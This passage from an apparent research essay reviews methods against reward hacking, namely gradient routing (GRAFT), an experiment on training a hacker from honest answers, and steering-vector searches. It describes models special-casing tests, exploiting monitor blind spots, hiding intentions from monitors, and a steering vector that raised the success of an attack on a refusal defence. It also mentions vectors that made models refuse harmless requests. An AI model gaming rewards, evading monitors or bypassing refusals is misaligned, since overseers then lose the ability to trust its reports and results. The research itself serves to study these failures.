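The penalty produced the same sort of agent as the gridworld's naive baseline. A developer relying on the monitor would have seen the hacking rate fall to zero and might have concluded that the model was honest. Changing the size of the penalty didn't help much. With GRAFT, the model after deletion solved about 16 percentage points more of the puzzles than the starting model when hacking was impossible, matching the best of the other methods.

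Ward and colleagues also tried two methods that encourage the hacking during training and remove the encouragement afterwards. Inoculation prompting uses a prompt that invites the model to hack, and preventative steering uses a contrastive steering vector computed from hacking and non-hacking responses. Presumably the hope is that training will instil less of the tendency in the model if the prompt or vector already supplies it. Both methods reduced hacking but did not eliminate it, and the resulting models were worse at the puzzles than GRAFT's. In a variant where only half the prompts allowed hacking, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT.

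These results are encouraging, but the puzzle suited routing because, without any intervention, the model mostly learned the one hack that the monitor could detect. Most of the hacking therefore had a label. If the model had mostly learned to remove the check, the monitor would have flagged nothing and both adapters would have learned to hack. GRAFT avoids pushing the model towards undetected hacks, but it can't do much about hacks that are undetected from the start unless absorption draws them into the forget adapter along with the detected ones.

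The team tested this harder case with a much smaller model, SmolLM2-135M, in six toy environments. In one, the model answers simple questions and earns an extra 0.1 for each use of "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite" when the question is about colour. The monitor detects all these words except "indeed". Ordinary training made the model use both "indeed" and "actually" often, and a penalty made it use "indeed" consistently. GRAFT avoided this in all six environments, and routing the detected hacks was enough to suppress the undetected ones.

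However, the team had to change the method to maintain performance in the toy environments. It used the same tasks as the anchor, with a penalty for flagged responses whenever only the retain adapter was active. This put some behavioural supervision back into the training, so the toy results can't be credited to routing alone. The model still didn't learn to exploit the monitor, perhaps because it never faced the penalty while both adapters were active.

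It is also unclear whether the forget adapter contained anything like a motive. An adapter that had only learned to write tests that always pass would explain most of the puzzle results, and deleting it would remove that trick rather than a pursuit of reward. The forget adapter's effect sometimes carried over to other kinds of reward hacking in other environments, which suggests something broader. But a general tendency to exploit rewards should carry over fairly widely, so occasional transfer is only limited evidence for one.

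In its largest experiment, the team used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen3-32B to imitate more capable models' recorded work on coding tasks. Some of that work contained reward hacking. Labelled hacks updated only the forget adapter, and a random 1% of the unlabelled examples served as the anchor. The resulting model never hacked when given prompts designed to elicit hacking, and it solved as many tasks as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. This seems to be a practical use for imperfect labels, although the model was copying other systems' hacks rather than discovering them through its own reward.

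Routing may not be necessary if a monitor makes no mistakes. *Steering RL Training*, a benchmark of ways to prevent reward hacking, reports that using a perfectly accurate monitor mitigated hacking, whether the developer penalised flagged responses or left them out of training. The models performed at least as well as one trained where hacking was impossible. The case for GRAFT therefore depends on how often real monitors have blind spots that a model can learn to exploit.

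### Learning to hack from honest answers

Accurately labeling a model's answers may not be enough to prevent reward hacking, because training also affects the reasoning behind the answers. Turner suggested an experiment on this, which Ariana Azarbal describes in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025). She and a collaborator designed it to test whether training a model only on answers that don't hack could make it more inclined to hack.

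They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, simple programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong in each problem. The model could pass all the tests only by writing a program that made a special exception for the wrong case, which counted as a hack. In the system prompt, they told the model to pass the tests even if this required special-casing, because otherwise it would get no reward. With this prompt, it hacked 28% of the time.

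They then removed the hacks. They sampled ten responses for each problem to find one without a hack, used a language model judge to discard any hacks that remained, and checked the results by hand, which was manageable because the final dataset had only 146 examples. Azarbal found two or three hacks that the judge had missed.

One copy of the model was trained on these examples with the original system prompt. Another was trained on the same responses without that prompt, as though the model had given them in response to an ordinary request. Azarbal calls the second method re-contextualisation. The test problems were new but came from the same source as the training problems.

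The first copy hacked less than before, as expected from training on honest solutions. The copy trained without the system prompt hacked significantly more, even though none of its training answers contained a hack. It hacked nearly as often as a model trained in the standard way only on hacks.

The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the answers. In one example, the model was asked for a function to find the smallest of three numbers, and a test case wrongly listed 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The model noticed the error and considered adding a condition to work around it, but then wrote the correct function. Half of the reasoning traces in the dataset mentioned the test cases. In 32% the model said it intended to pass them, and in 20% it identified the faulty one. With the system prompt removed, the request gave no reason for this focus on tests, so training made it part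 of how the model approached ordinary problems.

Azarbal also considered subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's traits from text that doesn't appear to express them. This tends to work when both models have the same starting point, so she trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's responses. Training without the system prompt increased hacking in GPT-4o. It decreased hacking in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already hacked often, but they still hacked more than copies trained with the prompt. Some of the effect must therefore come from the content of the responses, although subliminal learning may have added to it in GPT-4o-mini.

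A reader suggested that the results were opposite because training on these responses teaches the model both to reason more about hacking and to give honest answers. A model that seldom thinks about hacking would mainly learn to reason about it more, while a model that already hacks often would mainly learn to answer honestly. This explanation fits the four models, but nobody tested it by varying the initial hacking rate in a single model.

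Another reader pointed out that the model trained on hacks still had the system prompt asking for them during training, so it may have learned to hack mainly when asked. This makes the comparison with that model less striking. When Azarbal removed the prompt from the hacking examples too, training on them produced more hacking than any other condition.

A further test would be to train on the final programs without the reasoning. If hacking still increased, the cause would have to be in the answers themselves. Azarbal agreed that this test would be valuable, but the post doesn't report running it. She confirmed the effect only in this programming task and a multiple-choice version of it.

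### What a reward can strengthen without naming it

Turner sees the result as a success for the view that reward strengthens the computations behind an action, although the experiment used no reward during training. Selecting good responses and training on them resembles a round of reinforcement learning in which only those responses count, but ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't change the prompt between generating a response and learning from it. When Azarbal kept the prompt the same, hacking fell. She says the mechanism is almost certainly not why current frontier models hack their rewards.

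The experiment also doesn't show that training strengthens whatever computation produced an answer. One reader separated this claim from a weaker one, that training on written reasoning makes similar reasoning more likely. The weaker claim is enough to explain the results. A gradient update makes the same words more likely through whatever change to the network does so most easily, and that change may not strengthen the computation that first produced them.

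Even the weaker claim would matter for training. A developer who checks only final answers could reinforce a model's habit of looking for loopholes, as long as the model never ends up using them. GRAFT would not prevent this with a monitor that looks only at outcomes. Even a perfectly accurate one would flag none of the 146 examples, so the retain adapter would learn from all of them.

A monitor could instead look for suspicious intentions in the model's reasoning. Azarbal is wary of using one to set rewards, because researchers worry that a model trained against such a monitor will learn to leave its intentions out of its reasoning. The monitor might be better used for routing, where its flags would determine only which adapter learns from a response, and the model would gain no reward by hiding its intentions.

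## Which shard-theoretic assumptions each method needs

A method can owe something to shard theory in three ways. It can descend from the theory, meaning that the same people worked on both and kept asking related questions. The theory can motivate the method by making an idea look worth trying. Or the method can depend on the theory, so that it would fail or become pointless if the theory were false. People who use a method need to worry about whether shard theory is true only if the method depends on it.

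### People and programmes

Descent is easy to establish because Turner connects most of the work. He mentored Mack in the winter 2024 cohort of MATS and again during an extension of the programme, when Mack developed deep causal transcoders. The MATS page for the gradient routing paper by Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues lists four of the five authors as fellows, and the fifth is Turner. Goldman-Wetzler worked on the 800 coding vectors, then gradient routing, then the selective modularity agenda. Cloud later worked on SGTM, and he and Turner both worked on GRAFT and on distillation.

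This shows that a small group produced a series of related methods, but a mentor can pass on more than a theory, such as a taste for simple interventions. Other people also contributed. In their acknowledgements, Cloud and colleagues credit Edmund Mills with implementing ways to control how a network represents handwritten digits before anyone had come up with gradient routing. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, gave them feedback and helped fund the experiments on larger models.

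### What the researchers wrote

Mack's clearest statement about shard theory is in a footnote to *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*. He had just compared language models to hybrid organisms that can perform the same task in several modes. In the footnote, he says that others had suggested thinking of these modes as shards or as simulacra, which are characters that a language model simulates. He chose "latent behaviors" as a more "ontologically neutral term" and added that his method might eventually provide evidence for or against these theories.

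So Mack treated shard theory as something his method might help test, not as a premise. His stated motivation was that other researchers had found steering vectors for behaviours they already knew about, which made him wonder whether he could find some without supervision. One of the papers he cites for this is the 2023 work by Turner's group, so shard theory may have influenced him indirectly, by leading to the maze experiments and then to steering in GPT-2-XL. He also saw a similarity to research on image classifiers, where training can produce different solutions that behave differently on unfamiliar images.

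*Deep Causal Transcoding* doesn't mention shards, even in its footnotes. Mack draws on research into noise stability, methods for decomposing tables of derivatives, and theories of how networks use overlapping directions to represent more features than they have dimensions. He does refer to a broad theory of learning in one footnote, where he suggests that the way random disturbances fade might be a prediction of singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how neural networks learn.

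The main text of the gradient routing paper doesn't mention shard theory either. Cloud and colleagues relate their work to research on modular networks, unlearning and scalable oversight (supervising a system when reliable labels are scarce). When they argue that many different training objectives can reinforce the same behaviour, they cite a 2021 paper by Turner and others, published before shard theory. But their abstract lists three safety properties that depend on a network's internal mechanisms: transparency, the absence of harmful capabilities, and "reliable generalization of goals beyond the training distribution". The last concerns nearly the same question that shard theory was developed to answer.

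Turner used the word "shard" in a talk about the work of Cloud and colleagues, describing the gridworld agent as a network with "two shards, or two like little pieces". He may have added the second phrase for listeners who didn't know the term, and nothing else in the talk relies on the term. Still, he wanted the method partly because of what a model would do with its knowledge. He imagined a model trained to help with AI research, which might also learn human psychology as part of predicting text. He wanted it to help its developers without thinking so much about how to game them.

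I think the missing citations are weak evidence about what motivated the work, because researchers writing for a machine-learning audience have good reasons to leave out a theory that appeared mainly on forums, even if it influenced them. The missing citations are better evidence about whether the work depends on shard theory. If the argument for gradient routing had needed the theory, the paper would have had to explain it.

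### Older versions of the same ideas

Much of this research could probably have started without shard theory. Mack cites Subramani and colleagues (2022), who learned steering vectors from single prompts a year before the maze experiments. Turner's maze project was prompted by shard theory, but it also borrowed from earlier work on "truth vectors". The theory therefore seems to have given one group a reason to try steering early, when others were already working toward it in other ways.

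Even earlier, Ramesh and colleagues (2018) decomposed the Jacobian of an image-generating network into singular vectors, and about 32 of the resulting directions were interpretable. In *Deep Causal Transcoding*, Mack describes this as essentially the same algorithm as his linear DCT. Someone familiar with image generators could also have arrived at power steering without hearing of shards. The step that keeps Mack's input directions apart is similar to one that physicists had used since at least 2009.

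Gradient routing builds on a long history of modular networks. Cloud and colleagues cite Waibel and Hampshire (1992) as an early example of using information about the data to choose which module processes it. Gururangan and colleagues (2021) developed DEMix, in which switching off the experts for a domain of text approximates a model that never trained on that domain. This is very close to routing a capability and deleting it.

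Another old approach controls what a representation contains by training the encoder against a second network that tries to recover the unwanted information. The certificates in the digit experiment resemble this second network, but the team used them only for measurement. None of these precedents involves a theory of values.

### Comparing the methods

In the table below, "weaker form" means a claim about behaviours or knowledge that someone could accept while rejecting shard theory. "Training creates it" means the method is meant to produce the separation, which therefore doesn't have to exist beforehand.

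| Method | 1. Many context-dependent influences | 2. Reward is not the goal | 3. Influences are separable | 4. Training can shape them | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive steering | No | No | Weaker form | No | A direction has to change one behaviour without ruining the rest, but it needn't be a value. |
| MELBO and power steering | Weaker form | No | Weaker form | No | The model must have behaviours it doesn't normally show, and a push must be able to bring them out. |
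| Deep causal transcoders | Weaker form | No | Weaker form | No | The theory behind them assumes separate shallow circuits, which could just as well handle grammar as values. |
| Routing to remove knowledge, including SGTM | No | No | Training creates it | Weaker form | A developer has to control where a subject is learned, whatever the model pursues. |
| Gridworld agent | Yes | Yes | Training creates it | Yes | The remaining expert has to head for DIAMOND and not for whatever gives reward. |
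| Separate parameters for separate rewards | Yes | Yes | Training creates it | Yes | A reward for honesty has to build a motive that a developer can strengthen or remove separately. |
| GRAFT | Weaker form | Partly | Training creates it | Yes | Rewarded honest answers must not teach the remaining adapter to pursue reward. |

Both squares gave the routed gridworld agent the same reward, so a DIAMOND expert that had learned to pursue reward itself would have gone to whichever was nearer, even with the GHOST expert switched off. The expert generally headed for DIAMOND instead, but a network this small probably has no concept of reward apart from the squares, so this experiment could hardly have contradicted assumption 2.

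This assumption could fail in a large language model, which may already have thoughts about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Suppose the model gives an honest answer because it has worked out that honesty will earn the most reward in this case. Even a better monitor wouldn't flag the answer, so GRAFT's retain adapter would learn from it and might also learn the habit of working out what earns reward. Deleting the forget adapter would leave this habit in place. Ward and colleagues found almost no hacking after deletion, which suggests that no such general habit had developed in their number puzzle, but one might develop in longer and more varied training.

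### The case for independence

The searches need the weaker form of assumption 3 to hold only for what adding a vector can make the model do. In *Deep Causal Transcoding*, Mack explains that he cares about which behaviours he can bring out by changing the source layer, even if the network normally produces them elsewhere. An auditor who discovers that a model can write insecure code has learned something useful whether or not the vector corresponds to one of the model's own motives.

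Mack also defines MELBO as a list of requirements that many methods could meet. For example, he suggests sampling many answers from a model, sorting them into clusters and fine-tuning a separate copy of the model to imitate each cluster. This would draw out different behaviours without finding any directions, and it would make no sense to ask whether the method had isolated a shard.

One of his experiments shows how such a search can be useful without any view about values. Zou and colleagues (2024) had trained a version of Mistral-7B to produce gibberish in response to harmful requests, and reported that an attack on the model's activations succeeded only 6.2% of the time. Mack trained a DCT on eight harmful instructions, and his best vector made the attack succeed 62% of the time. An attacker who can only write prompts couldn't add the vector directly, but the developers of the defence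 would want to know about this weakness whatever they believe about what the model pursues.

It is even clearer that removing knowledge requires no assumptions about the model's values. A developer who uses SGTM to remove biology from a model needs biology to end up in the forget parameters, whether the model has many competing values, a single goal or none. Cloud and colleagues also propose monitoring a routed region, since strong activity there would indicate that the model was using the capability. A developer could then restrict access to it. This too requires only that the region contains the capability.

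Researchers outside Turner's circle have also used the methods for practical purposes, such as changing a model's conversational tone or isolating memorised text. These applications would work equally well if shard theory were false.

### The case for continued dependence

To change what a system pursues, Goldman-Wetzler and Cloud hope to train different parameters with different rewards, so that each part develops a different motivation. But if a capable agent instead has a single goal and a general ability to plan for it, it would make honest statements only when they served that goal. A reward for honesty might then train the chosen parameters to predict when honesty serves the goal. Strengthening those parameters would make the agent better at this prediction without making it care about honesty.

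The agenda therefore needs something like assumptions 1 and 2, but not the whole of shard theory. Someone could reject Pope and Turner's account of how human values form and still believe, for different reasons, that motives are separable. If advanced agents turn out to have one unified goal, though, the most ambitious use of gradient routing would lose much of its purpose.

DCTs might lose some of their value too. Mack warns that a very deep slice of a network could contain a "mesa-optimizer", a learned component that searches for ways to achieve a goal. A sum of shallow circuits can't describe such a component well. The method would still find useful steering vectors in an agent like this, but it might miss the part that safety researchers most want to understand. An auditor who relies on DCTs to reveal a model's motives therefore assumes that those motives are fairly simple responses to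 recognisable situations. That assumption is much closer to shard theory than anything the method needs for steering.

Gradient routing is less useful if assumption 3 holds. If ordinary training already separated a network's influences cleanly, a developer could train it as usual, then find the unwanted ones and delete them. The control experiments provide slight evidence against natural separation, since neither the halves of the digit code nor the gridworld experts specialised reliably without routing. However, this only shows that the influences didn't settle in the places the researchers had chosen. They could still have been separate directions spread across the same neurons.

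Something similar is true of assumption 4. The original plan for using shard theory was to shape values through experiences and rewards, and gradient routing adds a choice of which weights learn from each experience. Developers would need routing much less if they could already shape an agent's values reliably through rewards alone. So even the work closest to shard theory doesn't depend on that plan succeeding.

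### Whether the results support shard theory

The experiments might still be evidence for the theory even if the methods don't need it. Mack's vectors show that one prompt can bring out several quite different behaviours from the same model, as shard theory would lead us to expect. But other theories lead us to expect this too. The amount of support depends on how much more likely the result is under one theory than under another:

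new odds = old odds × P(result | shard theory) / P(result | rival theory)

Suppose we start with even odds between shard theory and the view that a language model simulates characters. If the probability of finding several modes is 0.9 under shard theory and 0.8 under the rival view, then finding them shifts the odds to 1.125 to 1, which should raise our confidence in shard theory from 50% to about 53%. These numbers are invented, but both real probabilities are presumably high, because anyone who has used a language model knows that it can behave in many ways.

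Some details of Mack's results seem to fit simulated characters better than shards. The Minecraft and Dungeons & Dragons vectors changed the setting in which the model understood a question. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* reports a similar effect in longer conversations from the two vectors that weakened refusals more generally. With one, the model tended to slip into fantasy or role-play, and with the other it tended to treat the conversation as being about a computer simulation. Mack had to keep reminding it that he was asking about the real world. A natural description is that the model adopted a fictional frame in which the request is acceptable. One could also say that steering activated a "fantasy shard", but "shard" would then mean little more than "mode".

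Most of this evidence also leaves out the role of reward. Mack found the step-by-step arithmetic vectors in a base model, so several modes can evidently arise without reinforcement learning. Finding several modes in a model trained with reinforcement learning therefore doesn't show that reward created them.

Refusal is probably the best candidate for a shard in the steering experiments. It is active when a request looks harmful and mostly inactive otherwise, and developers deliberately trained it into the model. In *Deep Causal Transcoding*, 240 of the 512 vectors Mack tested on Qwen-1.5-7B-Chat made the model accept harmful requests. The vectors overlapped more than random ones would, with an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.36, but they were far from identical.

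He then compared adding the vectors with removing their directions from the model, using a score that rises as the model becomes more inclined to accept:

| Intervention | Average of single directions | Best single direction | All the directions averaged into one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add source-layer directions | 7.85 | 14.19 | 9.80 |
| Remove source-layer directions | −2.39 | 5.94 | 7.30 |
| Remove target-layer directions | −3.91 | 1.73 | 2.55 |

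The best single vector worked better than the average when Mack added vectors, but the average worked best when he removed directions. He suggests that the model normally uses one primary direction to recognise harmful requests, and also has many secondary directions that can override a refusal when added. This would explain why Arditi and colleagues (2024) could disable refusals by removing one direction, even though adding any of hundreds of different vectors has a similar effect.

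A single primary direction would support assumption 3, because an experimenter could remove the influence in one place. But the direction may not be the influence itself. Mack interprets the source-layer direction as representing whether a request is harmful, and the target-layer direction as representing the decision to refuse. Removing the source-layer direction had a much larger effect, so the model may have stopped refusing because it no longer recognised harm, while its tendency to refuse harmful requests remained intact. It was similarly unclear whether the cheese vector affected motivation or perception.

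When Mack subtracted one of the two vectors that weakened refusals in Qwen-14B-Chat, the model refused to explain how to tie shoelaces and called the request dangerous. When he subtracted the other, it refused again but claimed not to know how. A refusal can therefore come from a mistaken judgement about harm or from something more like a denial of knowledge. A theory of what the model pursues has to distinguish between these, so it needs more evidence than a count of refusals.

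The routing experiments also can't settle whether ordinary training produces agents with separate influences, because the team designed the agent to have Turner's "two shards". The experiments do show that such an agent is possible and that a developer can steer it by removing one of the influences.

A better test would follow an influence as it forms during training. Suppose a developer rewards a model for admitting mistakes, but only when it is writing code. Shard theory suggests that the tendency should at first be tied to contexts like coding, because reward strengthens the computations active there. If training mainly makes the model more likely to simulate an honest character, the tendency should also appear in unrelated conversations, along with other traits of honest people. Neither prediction is very sharp, since a shard can generalise and a simulated character can be honest only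 in some contexts. But the developer could change which contexts receive reward and see whether the influence changes with them. Mack's searches examine only fully trained models, so they can't show this unless someone repeats them at many points throughout training.
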